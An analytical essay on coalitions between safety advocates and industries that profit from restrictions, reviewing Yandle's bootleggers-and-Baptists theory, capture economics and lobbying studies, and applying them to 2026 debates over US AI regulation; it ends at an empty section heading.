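# Alliances between safety advocates and threatened industries, and their record in restricting new technologies

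## Mixed coalitions of safety advocates and threatened businesses

For much of the twentieth century, many American states, especially in the South, banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptist churches campaigned for these Sunday closing laws, or blue laws, on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the laws because their legal competitors, the bars and liquor shops, had to close for the day.

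The economist Bruce Yandle built a theory of regulation around such coalitions. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body where he reviewed proposed rules, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. He recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many of them already knew quite a bit. He also found that people from the affected industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and sometimes feared that the economists would succeed in getting rid of some. He argued that businesses and workers want protection from competition and technological change, and that a carefully built rule can give it to them while the public believes the rule exists only for the public's benefit.

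Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) described how the two groups divide the work without needing to meet. The Baptists make the moral case in public, while the bootleggers supply money from the profits they expect. Yandle held that neither preaching nor campaign money is enough alone. After the vote, the Baptists also help the bootleggers by watching for violations, because bars that open illegally on Sundays compete with the bootleggers.

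Baptists and bootleggers do not want quite the same thing. "Bootleggers want to limit competition, not intake," Yandle wrote. A ban on Sunday drinking might have pleased the Baptists, but it would have ruined the bootleggers' best day for sales, so bootleggers could support only a ban on legal sales.

A mixed coalition is an open or tacit alliance between safety advocates, who want to limit a technology because of the harm it may do, and groups with a financial stake in the same limits. Yandle's phrase for such alliances, "bootleggers and Baptists", is now used well beyond Sunday closing laws. *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021) applies it to other alcohol rules in Indiana and Kentucky, such as limits on producers who want to supply shops without a wholesaler.

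Yandle called his theory "novel but crude" and supported it with a series of examples. By 1999 he was finding bootleggers and Baptists "everywhere", but he did not count the campaigns that churches won alone or those that mixed coalitions lost. His examples therefore illustrate a pattern but do not show how often such coalitions win, or for whom.

### Capture, carve-outs and other terms

*Regulatory capture* happens when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or some other private interest, instead of the public. London's weavers achieved this in the thirteenth century, when Magna Carta required all cloth woven in England to match the London standard.

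*Licensing* means that nobody may make or sell a product until an authority has approved it or its maker. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before a company can market it. *Preemption* means that a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Hashim reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that a draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic would override laws on the most advanced AI models in California, New York and Illinois. A *carve-out* exempts a particular group or product from a rule. Anthropic's draft has one for state child-safety laws.

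*Defection* occurs when a partner stops supporting the restriction, or turns against it, because its interests have changed. The telephone company AT&T wanted its regulated monopoly less and less after microwave, computer and satellite technology created a more profitable market that the same regulation barred it from entering.

### Threatened incumbents and leading producers

People often speak of "industry" backing a restriction as though industry were one thing. It covers at least two partners with very different positions.

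A threatened incumbent is an established business, profession or workforce that stands to lose income to the new technology, such as actors whose faces and voices AI systems can imitate or drivers whose work self-driving cars could take over. A leading producer is a company already strong in the restricted technology, and it may gain if rules keep rivals out. Anthropic and OpenAI are examples, since both are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models.

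A rule that actors or drivers help to write will tend to cover the uses of a technology that compete with them, and these may overlap very little with the uses that worry safety advocates. An actor, for example, can lose work to a cheap voice-cloning program that threatens nobody's life, but loses none to a model that helps somebody design a pathogen. Workers can also settle if employers offer a good enough contract, leaving the safety advocates to carry on alone. Nor do workers always start out in favour of restrictions. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that AI companies and unions have joined a new group that aims to work with governments on standards for data centres.

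A leading producer knows the technology better than almost anyone, so poorly targeted rules are less of a problem. But because it must follow the rule itself, it has every reason to prefer one that costs it little and costs others a lot, a tactic economists call raising rivals' costs. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made this charge against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants Congress to require risk assessments and independent audits. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" because big laboratories can absorb fixed costs that the makers of small custom models cannot. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. A rule that burdens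 the makers of such models may therefore be well targeted.

A leading producer can also ask for too little regulation. Hashim objected that Anthropic's draft would let outside evaluators certify themselves and would require the government to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. His larger fear was that a weak law would prevent a stronger one. His complaint and Sacks's could both apply to one rule, if its paperwork deterred start-ups while the government still lacked the power to stop a large laboratory's model. Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), noted that the companies warned of catastrophe while also requesting, among other things, immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator for AI alone and preemption of state laws.

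In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that a leading company can pull others towards safer practice, because recruits and customers reward it and rivals copy what works. He conceded that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but maintained that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A general slowdown could well preserve its lead.

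### Questions to put to each case

Coalition members' sincerity is hard to judge from outside, but the effects of a restriction are easier to find out. The main things to establish are whether the restriction passed, whether its terms served the safety goal, who profited, how long it lasted, and what ended it.

If Yandle is right, mixed coalitions should be good at passing laws, so a win in the legislature is only weak evidence that the safety advocates chose their partner well. The terms of the law are better evidence. Yandle's favourite example from the 1970s is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers (devices that take sulphur out of the smoke), even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal and most environmental groups celebrated. A simple limit on emissions would have let plants buy cleaner western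 coal instead, which would have reduced sales of scrubbers and eastern coal.

A business profiting from a restriction is not in itself an argument against the restriction. In the early 1990s, court decisions and federal rules closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land. It also hired wildlife biologists to search for owl habitat, though not on its own timberland. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the company earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, up 81% from a year earlier. Yandle rightly describes this as a bootlegger's victory, but the owl's habitat was also protected. Asking who profited is still useful because it helps predict who will later defend the rule and who will try to bend it.

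Yandle listed shocks that can turn firms against the rules that protect them, including new technology, as at AT&T, population shifts, and unexpected changes in the price of labour or materials. Regulated truckers, for instance, had to drive roundabout routes and return empty, and when fuel prices jumped, the arrangement began to cost them more than it was worth. Self-interest can also move a company toward supporting regulation. In June 1998 Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed the Kyoto protocol on greenhouse gases. Friends of the Earth claimed the credit, but Shell's chairman talked about promoting natural gas in countries with large coal reserves, and gas stood to gain from limits on carbon. Yandle also remarked in 1983 that after perhaps a century of agitation for Sunday closing, saloons still existed and were usually open on Sundays.

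Safety advocates can also win a restriction and leave people worse off if their business partner's product is more harmful than the one restricted. The writer Willie Morris grew up in Mississippi when the whole state was dry, and remembered bootleggers who stayed open at all hours and sold to customers of any age. The son of one of the most prosperous bootleggers drove a new Buick with three church bumper stickers urging people to vote dry. A legal bar with a licence to lose would probably have served fewer children. Yandle found something similar in pesticides. Companies with government permits for their insecticides benefit when environmental groups oppose easier entry for new ones, some of which are less risky.

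### AI in late 2026, and the kinds of evidence

These questions are pressing for AI because American law may soon change, and safety advocates are choosing partners before the text of a federal law is settled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that their leaders want a bill, though the White House may resist it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on their own industry, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first such appeal, VandeHei and Allen found that it had produced no new laws. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, found that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in November, and counted $72.3 million of election spending by political committees focused on AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks, in *US Midterms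 Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026), cautioned that it is unclear how far AI swayed the vote for Congress. They also described a split among safety advocates between those who would press developers to stop advancing and those who would rather see the most responsible developers in the lead. An adviser to the campaign group Guardrails Alliance, themayadecline (2026), in *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, wanted the movement to learn from labour and the populist left, and warned it not to expect help from any frontier laboratory once serious checks on that laboratory's power are proposed.

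The evidence available to safety advocates is uneven. Economic theory can predict what a business partner is likely to want and when it is likely to leave, but not how often either happens. Statistical studies and experiments can test whether mixed coalitions win more often than other lobbies, although lobbyists tend to pick fights they expect to win, and a law they win may be poor for safety. Collections of cases give a sense of the range, but their compilers remember the famous restrictions and miss the ones that never got out of committee. A single case history can trace who asked for which clause and when a partner changed sides, but it cannot show what would have happened in the same country without the coalition. Measurements of effect come closest to showing whether the harm fell, which is what safety advocates care about, though they usually leave open how much the commercial partner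 contributed. The AI campaigns of 2023 to 2026 are the closest in subject but provide the weakest evidence on durability, since the oldest is only about three years old.

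## What economic theory predicts about these alliances

The drinkers who could not legally buy beer on Sundays far outnumbered the bootleggers who profited, but the closing laws survived for decades. Economists usually explain such results by the difficulty of organising. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to act on a shared interest because each member enjoys the benefit whether or not they helped to win it. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $2 a year each and brings five companies $20 million each. The customers lose $200 million and the companies gain only $100 million. But hardly any customer will spend a day fighting over $2, while each company could pay for lobbyists out of its own gain even if the other four paid nothing.

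Olson also argued that large groups can organise by offering members something useful, such as insurance or a professional journal, and lobbying on the side. Churches fit this quite well. Baptists already met every week for other reasons, so a campaign against liquor took little extra effort. People who worry about a new technology usually have no such organisation, which is one reason to look for a partner that does.

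### What industries ask for

The Chicago economist George Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries obtain regulation from political parties in exchange for votes and money. He held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. According to ProMarket (2021), an online magazine from the University of Chicago, Stigler got from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organise best. He noted in a footnote, though, that nobody had tested Olson's account of how lobbies fund themselves.

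An industry can ask the state for cash, control over who enters its market, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer control over entry to cash, because newcomers would soon arrive to share the cash. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the public at least $5 billion a year, although the industry would have valued $2.5 billion in cash just as much. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, had not let in any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

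Threatened incumbents care most about measures against substitutes. In the 1920s and 1930s trucks began taking freight from the railways, and by the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so road safety cannot explain the difference.

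Stigler also compared truck weight limits across the states. They were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (trucks competed less on long hauls), and where the roads were better. The first two results fit his theory, but the third fits the public-interest explanation equally well, since good roads can bear heavier trucks.

His statistics on occupational licences were weaker. Larger and more urban occupations tended to get licences earlier, but more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. Veterinarians sell to a well-defined group, livestock farmers, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed them later. Organised customers can delay a restriction that scattered customers would accept.

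Stigler thought that the political process limits what industries gain from regulation. Legislators favour small firms: the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest only 3.8%. Official procedures also take time and money, and powerful outsiders gain a say. For example, regulators placed television channels in small communities where they did not maximise the industry's revenue. A safety advocate can be an outsider of this kind, so even Stigler's theory allows for advocates to improve a rule at some cost to the industry's profits.

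### Why the moral partner is worth money

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, put the politician's problem into mathematics in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In a simplified version, a politician sets the price p in an industry that earns profit π. Support V falls when customers pay more and rises when the industry earns more. The politician's best price is the one at which

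−V_p = V_π × dπ/dp

The left side is the support lost among customers when the price rises slightly. The right side is the support gained from the industry through its extra profit. Since the left side is above zero, profit must still be rising at the chosen price. The politician therefore sets the price below the one the industry would choose, and customers lose less than they would under full capture.

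Yandle's theory fits this equation. Voters who believe that a restriction protects them will tolerate a higher price or a missing product. This makes the left side smaller and lets the politician give the industry more of what it wants. Yandle made the same point without algebra. A politician who makes a "Baptist" appeal lets voters feel that they are endorsing accepted values, and can also collect support from grateful bootleggers. In 1990 the economist J. F. Shogren published *The Optimal Subsidization of Baptists by Bootleggers*.

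If their moral case is worth money to a business, safety advocates could bargain by withholding their support until the text of the rule is good enough. Their bargaining position is probably strongest before the vote, because the business needs them less once the law has passed.

Whether any bargaining happens depends on the form of the coalition. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2014), Yandle and the present-day economist Adam Smith distinguished four forms. In the covert form, there is no organised moral group, and the business uses moral language itself. Yandle had already described a similar case. When members of Congress from oil states attacked the subsidy for corn-based ethanol, the National Corn Growers Association used Earth Day 1998 to advertise ethanol as a remedy for global warming, and the subsidy survived.

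In the noncooperative form, both groups seek the same rule without dealing with each other, as the original bootleggers and Baptists did. In the cooperative form, one group directly helps the other, for example by giving the moral group money or a platform. Something like this happened in Arkansas in 2014, when liquor stores in counties that allowed alcohol sales joined religious leaders to oppose legalizing sales statewide. The stores stood to lose customers who drove in from dry counties. In the coordinated form, politicians assemble the coalition. Smith and Yandle's main example was the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which large retailers, insurers and healthcare providers supported alongside public-interest advocates.

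Advocates who never speak to their industry allies keep their independence, but industry lobbyists may then write the details of the rules while the advocates campaign for the principle. Cooperating lets advocates ask for better terms, but they risk coming to depend on the industry's money. When a politician coordinates the coalition, much depends on that politician, who may trade away a safety clause to keep an insurer or a retailer on board.

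### Raising rivals' costs

A company can also profit from a rule that it has to obey itself, by raising its rivals' costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared this tactic with a price war, in which a company sells at a loss for a while in the hope of driving others out. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require such losses, because the rivals cut their output and the company can immediately raise its price or take a larger share of the market, even if they stay in business. Their example was a compulsory product standard, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the leading firm.

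If an approval costs $20 million per product, however many units the maker sells, it adds $0.20 a unit for a company selling 100 million units and $20 a unit for a company selling 1 million. If the product sells for $10, the smaller company has to close.

Unequal costs alone do not make the rule profitable for the large company. Suppose it earns $2 a unit, or $200 million in all, and competes with ten small companies that sell 1 million units each. The rule closes all ten, and half of their sales move to the large company. At the old price it earns $210 million and pays $20 million for approval, which leaves it $10 million worse off. But if it can charge 30 cents more with the small companies gone, without losing any of these sales, it earns $241.5 million before the approval cost and $221.5 million after it, a gain of $21.5 million.

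Salop and Scheffman derived a general condition for a dominant firm facing many small rivals. The rule pays if

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) ε_S)]

Here ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the increase in its rivals' cost of making one more unit, and σ is the firm's market share. ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and ε_S measures how strongly the rivals expand. The right side is how much the dominant firm can raise its price while selling as much as before. Suppose the rule adds $2 per unit to the rivals' costs, the firm has 60% of the market, ε is 0.5 and ε_S is 2. The right side is then about $1.23, and the firm would back the rule if its own average cost rose by less than that. Where customers can easily do without the product, ε is high and the firm has little to gain.

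The cost of getting a product approved is mostly fixed, meaning it does not change with the number of units sold. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that a firm may gain from raising fixed costs even when its own rise as much as everybody else's. Suppose a market gives a single seller $900 million before fixed costs, two sellers $400 million each, and three sellers $225 million each. With fixed costs of $250 million, the market supports two sellers, each making a profit of $150 million. If one of them gets a rule that raises fixed costs to $400 million, neither will make a profit while both stay. If the other leaves, the remaining firm's profit rises to $500 million, even after it pays the extra $150 million. The result depends on the rival believing that the firm behind the rule will stay. Hviid and Olczak argued that it should believe this, since a firm that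 planned to leave would not bother to raise costs for everyone.

#### A size threshold

Legislators often exempt small firms, as Stigler's account of those firms' political strength would suggest. If the approval applied only to companies that sell at least 5 million units, the ten small companies would stay open, and the large company would pay $20 million and gain nothing. A leading producer that supported the rule for profit should then oppose it, or at least the exemption.

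The threshold also discourages growth. A company that grows to 5 million units owes $4 a unit for the approval, twice its $2 margin, and must sell 10 million units to cover it. Companies will therefore stay below 5 million or sell themselves to a larger competitor, which protects the leading producer from medium-sized challengers. If that protection is worth more than $20 million to the leading producer, it may support the rule even with the exemption. Charging everyone 20 cents a unit would remove this advantage.

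Whether exempting small producers is good for safety depends on the hazard. A sales threshold makes sense when harm grows with the number of units sold, but it is dangerous when a tiny producer can cause a disaster. AI bills that set their thresholds by revenue raise the same issue.

#### The cheapest rivals to exclude

Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, asked which rule a company would choose if its rivals could lobby against it. In one example, a first rule brings the company 100 and costs its rivals 80, while a second brings it 90 and costs them 50. If the company only has to show that it could outspend its rivals, it picks the first rule. If it has to spend as much as they stand to lose, the first rule leaves it with 20 and the second with 40, so it picks the second.

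Companies seeking to restrict competition do best to target rivals that have not yet entered the market. An established rival has already paid for its factory and will fight hard to keep the income from it. A newcomer has not yet invested, so it loses much less by staying out, but its extra supply would lower the price just as much. The analysis assumes that consumers cannot organise and leaves them out of the bidding, so it probably exaggerates what companies can get when a campaign has public attention.

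### Why businesses prefer quotas to taxes

In *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked why governments so often limit pollution directly when most economists recommend taxing it. They answered that polluters prefer the limits.

In a simple example, ten factories each make 100 units at a cost of $10 a unit, including a normal return to the owners, and sell them at that price. The government wants to cut total output from 1,000 units to 900, and customers would pay $12 a unit for 900. If it imposes a tax of $2 a unit, all ten factories lose money until one closes. The price then reaches $12, the remaining nine keep $10 a unit, and the government collects $1,800. If it instead gives each factory a quota of 90 units, the price also rises to $12, but the factories keep the extra $2. If the lower output raises their cost to $10.10 a unit, each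 makes an extra profit of $171. Pollution falls by a tenth under either policy.

A quota can raise the profits of existing factories, but the extra profit would attract new ones, so the owners benefit only if the government also bars newcomers. Permits benefit existing firms in the same way if the government gives them out free, while an auction passes most of the gain to the government, much as a tax does. Stigler observed that the government gave oil quotas to refiners for free. Yandle asked whether anyone could think of a firm that had lobbied for more taxes, unless someone else would be paying them.

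Main and Baird (1976), in a comment also titled *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, found an error in a separate model about two consumers in Buchanan and Tullock's paper. More important for safety, Yohe argued in another comment under that title that economists' general preference for taxes is doubtful when costs and harms are uncertain. A tax fixes the price of doing harm but leaves the amount to the market, whereas a quota fixes the amount, so someone who fears a catastrophe above a certain level may reasonably want the quota. Fullerton (2001), in *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, found that governments can design eight kinds of policy, including taxes and permits, to be equally efficient while benefiting different people. A safety advocate can therefore accept a business partner's request for a quota and still argue about who receives the permits.

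### Predictions to test against the cases

These theories lead to fairly specific expectations about any restriction that a mixed coalition wins.

- The business partner will want limits on who may sell, or a required technology, and will resist taxes and auctions. Yandle expected firms that already use a technology, or hold a patent on it, to resist performance standards, which set a result and let each firm find its own way there. A partner that lobbies for a tax on its own product would count against the theory.
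- Existing products will get easier terms than new ones, often through a "grandfather clause" that exempts whatever is already on sale. Carve-outs will follow the partner's products more closely than they follow the danger, as the Texas truck limits did. The approval rules for e-cigarettes, which Yandle and colleagues later analysed, are a natural place to check this.
- Restrictions that mainly hurt scattered customers and future companies will pass more easily than those that hurt an organised industry. A ban that raises costs for a few large business customers should run into trouble.
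- Leading producers will support fixed costs and oppose exemptions for small firms. Threatened incumbents may be indifferent to the rule's cost, as long as it covers the product that competes with them.
- The partner will help to enforce the rule against competitors but not against itself. Safety advocates will have to watch the partner's own conduct, and any harm from the new technology that does not affect the partner's sales.
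- The partner will defect once the rule no longer pays. If a partner's profits from the restriction disappear and it goes on supporting the restriction for years, it probably had other motives.
- A restriction with both kinds of supporter should last longer than one with only one kind. Yandle's claim was about durable regulation, so a quick victory followed by repeal would not confirm it.

Money can influence details that voters never see, so the first two predictions are the easiest to check in the text of a law. Checking them also requires a comparison with safety rules that no business wanted, many of which have grandfather clauses because legislators dislike closing existing factories. These clauses support the theory only if they are more common, or more generous, where a business partner was involved.

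### Objections and replies

Critics complain that the theory can explain anything. Stigler knew of rules that plainly hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but he called them exceptions and said the same theory could explain them. By 1999 Yandle was calling the European Union a bootlegger, because it opposed a carbon-trading scheme that would have saved American companies money. Congress deregulated the airlines, Stigler's own example of an industry closed to new entrants, in 1978, only seven years after his article. Yandle's explanation included rising energy prices, new aircraft and published research on the effects of those changes, but he offered it after the event.

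In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), Posner considered the economists' version of capture theory the most promising but found significant weaknesses in it and in the research behind it. Much later, a contributor to ProMarket wrote that Stigler "overclaims", since businesses have almost certainly not benefited from some regulations. Yandle's 1983 essay mentions voters only briefly, as people who might discover that a rule costs them more than it gives them, and he did not consider that they might demand a restriction themselves. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* overstates the gap when it criticises the absence of voters from the essay.

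Economists can use the theory to rule out some explanations for a rule. Salop and colleagues pointed out that if a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and produce monopoly profits, a company's wish for such profits cannot explain it. Ruling out that motive does not prove that the rule serves the public. They also admitted that there was little decisive evidence of companies seeking profits through regulation, at least as the only explanation, and that a rule can help consumers and enrich producers at once. Economists can also write down the theory's predictions before looking at a case.

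A shared interest also does not prove that a company influenced a rule. Weyerhaeuser profited from the protection of the spotted owl, but Yandle's account contains no evidence that the company brought it about. Some recent writing on AI also lacks evidence of influence. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance, argues that AI safety advocates may be sincere but that the result is the same as if industry had lobbied directly. It does not identify a clause that a company obtained through such advocacy.

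In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss called for much stricter proof of capture. They argued that a researcher must set out what the public interest required, in a form others can dispute, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause it. They also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, from weak capture, where the industry has made the regulation worse but the public still benefits from it.

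By this standard, even the evidence of capture in the Texas truck limits is incomplete. The clause is hard to explain by any public purpose, and it helped the railways, but Stigler inferred their involvement from the clause and did not describe what their lobbyists did. Lobbying often leaves few records, so a strict test will miss some real capture. An advocate choosing a partner also has to decide earlier, and on less evidence, than a historian judging an agency. The advocate can reasonably base that decision on the partner's likely profit under each draft of the rule, even if that profit would not prove capture afterwards.

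Advocates can also use the distinction between weak and strong capture. The scrubber requirement was wasteful, but the 1977 Clean Air Act may still have left the air cleaner than it would have been with no law, which would make the act a case of weak capture.

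## Statistical studies and experiments on mixed lobbying coalitions

Political scientists study how much a mixture of partners helps by recording who lobbied on each of a large set of bills or regulations, then comparing the coalitions that got their way with those that did not. They usually write about "diverse" coalitions, which bring together organisations of different kinds, rather than using Yandle's terms. Most mixed coalitions are diverse, but so is a coalition of a church and a consumer group, even if neither profits from the restriction. These studies therefore test Yandle's theory only roughly.

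*Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, 2025) reviewed 80 articles from 1985 to 2023. Of these, 41 dealt with the United States and 25 with the European Union, and 42 used statistics on many cases. Researchers disagree about what to count as a coalition. Schlozman and Tierney reported in 1986 that 90% of American lobbying organisations worked in coalitions, while Baumgartner and colleagues, who counted only formal coalitions on a particular issue, put the share at 7% in 2009. Mahoney and Baumgartner noted that organisations on the same side may not know about each other. A study of joint letters would have missed the original bootleggers and Baptists, who never signed one.

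### Diversity and lobbying success

In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 coalitions that lobbied on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. She measured success by how far each coalition got the policy it wanted. Diverse coalitions had significantly more success than less diverse ones on issues that drew a lot of lobbying, but coalitions of similar organisations did better on obscure issues.

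In her explanation, a business association and a charity that agree on a proposal show policymakers that it has broad support, but reaching agreement takes effort, and each partner risks its reputation by appearing with the other. When many lobbyists compete over an issue, policymakers worry more about making a decision that lacks broad support, so the partners have a stronger reason to settle their differences. When an issue attracts little attention, showing broad support does little to help the partners, but the effort and the risk remain.

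Junk found it worrying that policymakers reward broad coalitions only on issues that attract heavy lobbying. Stigler and Olson would have expected this, since a compact industry does best when no one else lobbies. The study covers 122 coalitions, but the amount of lobbying varies by issue rather than by coalition, so the comparison between busy and obscure issues rests on only 50 issues across five countries.

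American regulation offers a larger set of cases. A federal agency that wants to make a rule publishes a draft, invites comments from anybody, and must respond to them when it issues the final version. For *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), Dwidar collected the comments that organisations had signed together on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. She had explained her measure of influence earlier, in the Niskanen Center podcast *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019). Groups often propose exact wording, and agencies often copy it, so she used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much language each comment shared with the final rule. Quotations from the draft rule could have inflated her scores by appearing in both documents. She removed them by hand from about 225 comments, and the corrected scores correlated with the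 originals at about 0.92.

Agencies adopted more wording from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, such as a company like Sony working with a civil liberties group. Dwidar called the size of the effects "really striking". Coalitions of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups had no such advantage, nor did business-dominated coalitions. She thought that partners who had already bridged their differences sent agencies better information, and that officials with thousands of comments to read treated the agreement as a sign of credibility.

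In 2019 Dwidar reported no advantage for better-resourced coalitions, but her published article found that larger and richer coalitions had more influence. Her companion study, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2021), examined groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. It found that working in a coalition did not by itself bring more influence on behalf of these groups' most disadvantaged members, but organisational diversity and financial capacity did. A safety group with a small budget may therefore gain from a business partner both because the partner is a different kind of organisation and because it has money, and these two effects would be hard to separate.

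Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence on rules that attracted little attention. This result concerns coalitions in general, so it is compatible with Junk's finding that diverse coalitions lose their advantage on obscure issues. Still, many federal rules are obscure, and diversity helped in the sample as a whole. This may be because an agency has to answer the comments it receives and may have to defend the rule in court, so a proposal that several kinds of organisation can accept saves it trouble even if the public never hears of the rule.

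### Committee agendas in Congress

In *Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz (2017) looked at an earlier stage, when a congressional committee decides whether to take up a bill. His data came from MapLight, a nonprofit that records which groups support and oppose bills, and his main analysis covered 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. He sorted the groups into 430 industries and causes and counted how many different ones stood on each side, so three drug companies count as one interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three. He counted a bill as successful if a committee held a session to amend it or voted to send it to the full chamber.

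Lorenz found that bills were more likely to get the committee's attention when their supporters came from more industries and causes than their opponents. With everything else held at its average, a bill one standard deviation above the average on this measure was 9.3 percentage points more likely to get attention than a bill one standard deviation below it, a difference of about 18 interests. In the same comparison for the number of supporting organisations, a bigger lead over opponents reduced the chance by 10.8 points.

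If a bill's supporters already outnumber its opponents, he estimates that adding one more organisation of a kind already on board lowers the odds of consideration (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by about 1%. Adding one from an industry or cause not yet represented raises them by about 2%. For a coalition of ten AI safety groups, an actors' union or a child-protection charity would be a better addition than an eleventh safety group.

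A bill's sponsor matters more than any of this. The odds for a bill from a majority-party member of the relevant committee were about twelve times those for a bill from a minority-party member outside it, and Lorenz estimates that a coalition would need 76 additional industries and causes to make up the difference. Diversity had a detectable benefit only for bills from the majority party. It also helped only when different parties held Congress and the White House, as they will from January 2027. Among 140 minority-party bills introduced when the other party controlled both Congress and the White House, campaign money helped and diversity hurt, though Lorenz was reluctant to draw conclusions from so few.

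Across the full set of bills, campaign donations made little difference. Lorenz added up what each side's industries and causes had given to candidates in that election cycle. Each additional $2,675,000, enough for one political committee to give the maximum to every member of Congress, raised the odds by less than 1%, and he could not rule out an effect of zero. This is a weak test of what a rich partner can do, because he counted everything an industry gave, whether or not it cared about the bill, and left out what it spent on lobbyists.

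Cohen, Struthers and colleagues found a similar result in California. Letters of support from smaller groups that do little lobbying made a bill more likely to pass committee, particularly when the groups differed from one another.

### Who joins, and when

All these researchers observed coalitions that lobbyists had chosen to form. If lobbyists choose partners unlike themselves mainly when a bill is already likely to do well, those partners will look more useful than they are.

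Suppose a legislature passes 60 of 100 popular bills and 20 of 100 unpopular ones. Businesses and charities team up to support 50 of the popular bills and 10 of the unpopular ones, without changing any votes. About 32 of their 60 bills will pass, or 53%, compared with about 48 of the other 140, or 34%. A researcher who could not see which bills were popular would credit the coalitions with raising the pass rate by 19 percentage points, about twice the effect that Lorenz found.

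The error can also make coalitions look less useful than they are. If lobbyists accept an awkward partnership only when the opposition is strong, coalitions will be overrepresented in the hard fights. Phinney, whose 2017 work Lorenz used, found that diverse coalitions tend to form on prominent issues with uncertain effects and closely matched sides. Lorenz controlled for how many groups lobbied on each bill and how evenly they divided, but had no good measure of uncertainty.

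In *Lobbying makes (strange) bedfellows* (2017), Beyers and De Bruycker studied 72 policies that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010, drawing on 143 interviews with representatives of interest organisations. Coalitions of business and non-business groups usually appeared on issues that the public cared about and the media covered. Non-governmental organisations that depended less on support from members were strongly inclined to join coalitions. This may be because members dislike compromise, in which case safety groups with paying members may find an industry alliance harder to sustain than groups funded by grants.

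In *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, Heaney and Leifeld (2018) used interviews with congressional staff and lobbyists on American health policy and found that groups contributed more to coalitions that spanned both parties. They argued that groups may take bipartisan membership as a sign that the coalition will win. Dwidar found that bipartisan coalitions had no such advantage in federal rulemaking, where officials rather than elected politicians write the text. Bipartisan membership could still help in Congress, though some groups may be overrating it.

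Junk and Aizenberg (2025), in *Strange bedfellows, no thanks!*, surveyed organisations in seven European countries and at EU level about hypothetical partners for putting an issue on the agenda. Using hypothetical partners separates an organisation's willingness to cooperate from the history that led it to its present partners. The experiment tested whether organisations preferred partners they already knew, partners like themselves, and partners who would not harm their reputation. As the title suggests, unlike partners had limited appeal. If most organisations avoid them, the mixed coalitions in statistical studies are the unusual ones whose members thought the alliance worth the risk, and a typical safety group that forced itself into such an alliance could do worse than the average.

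### Experiments on the public

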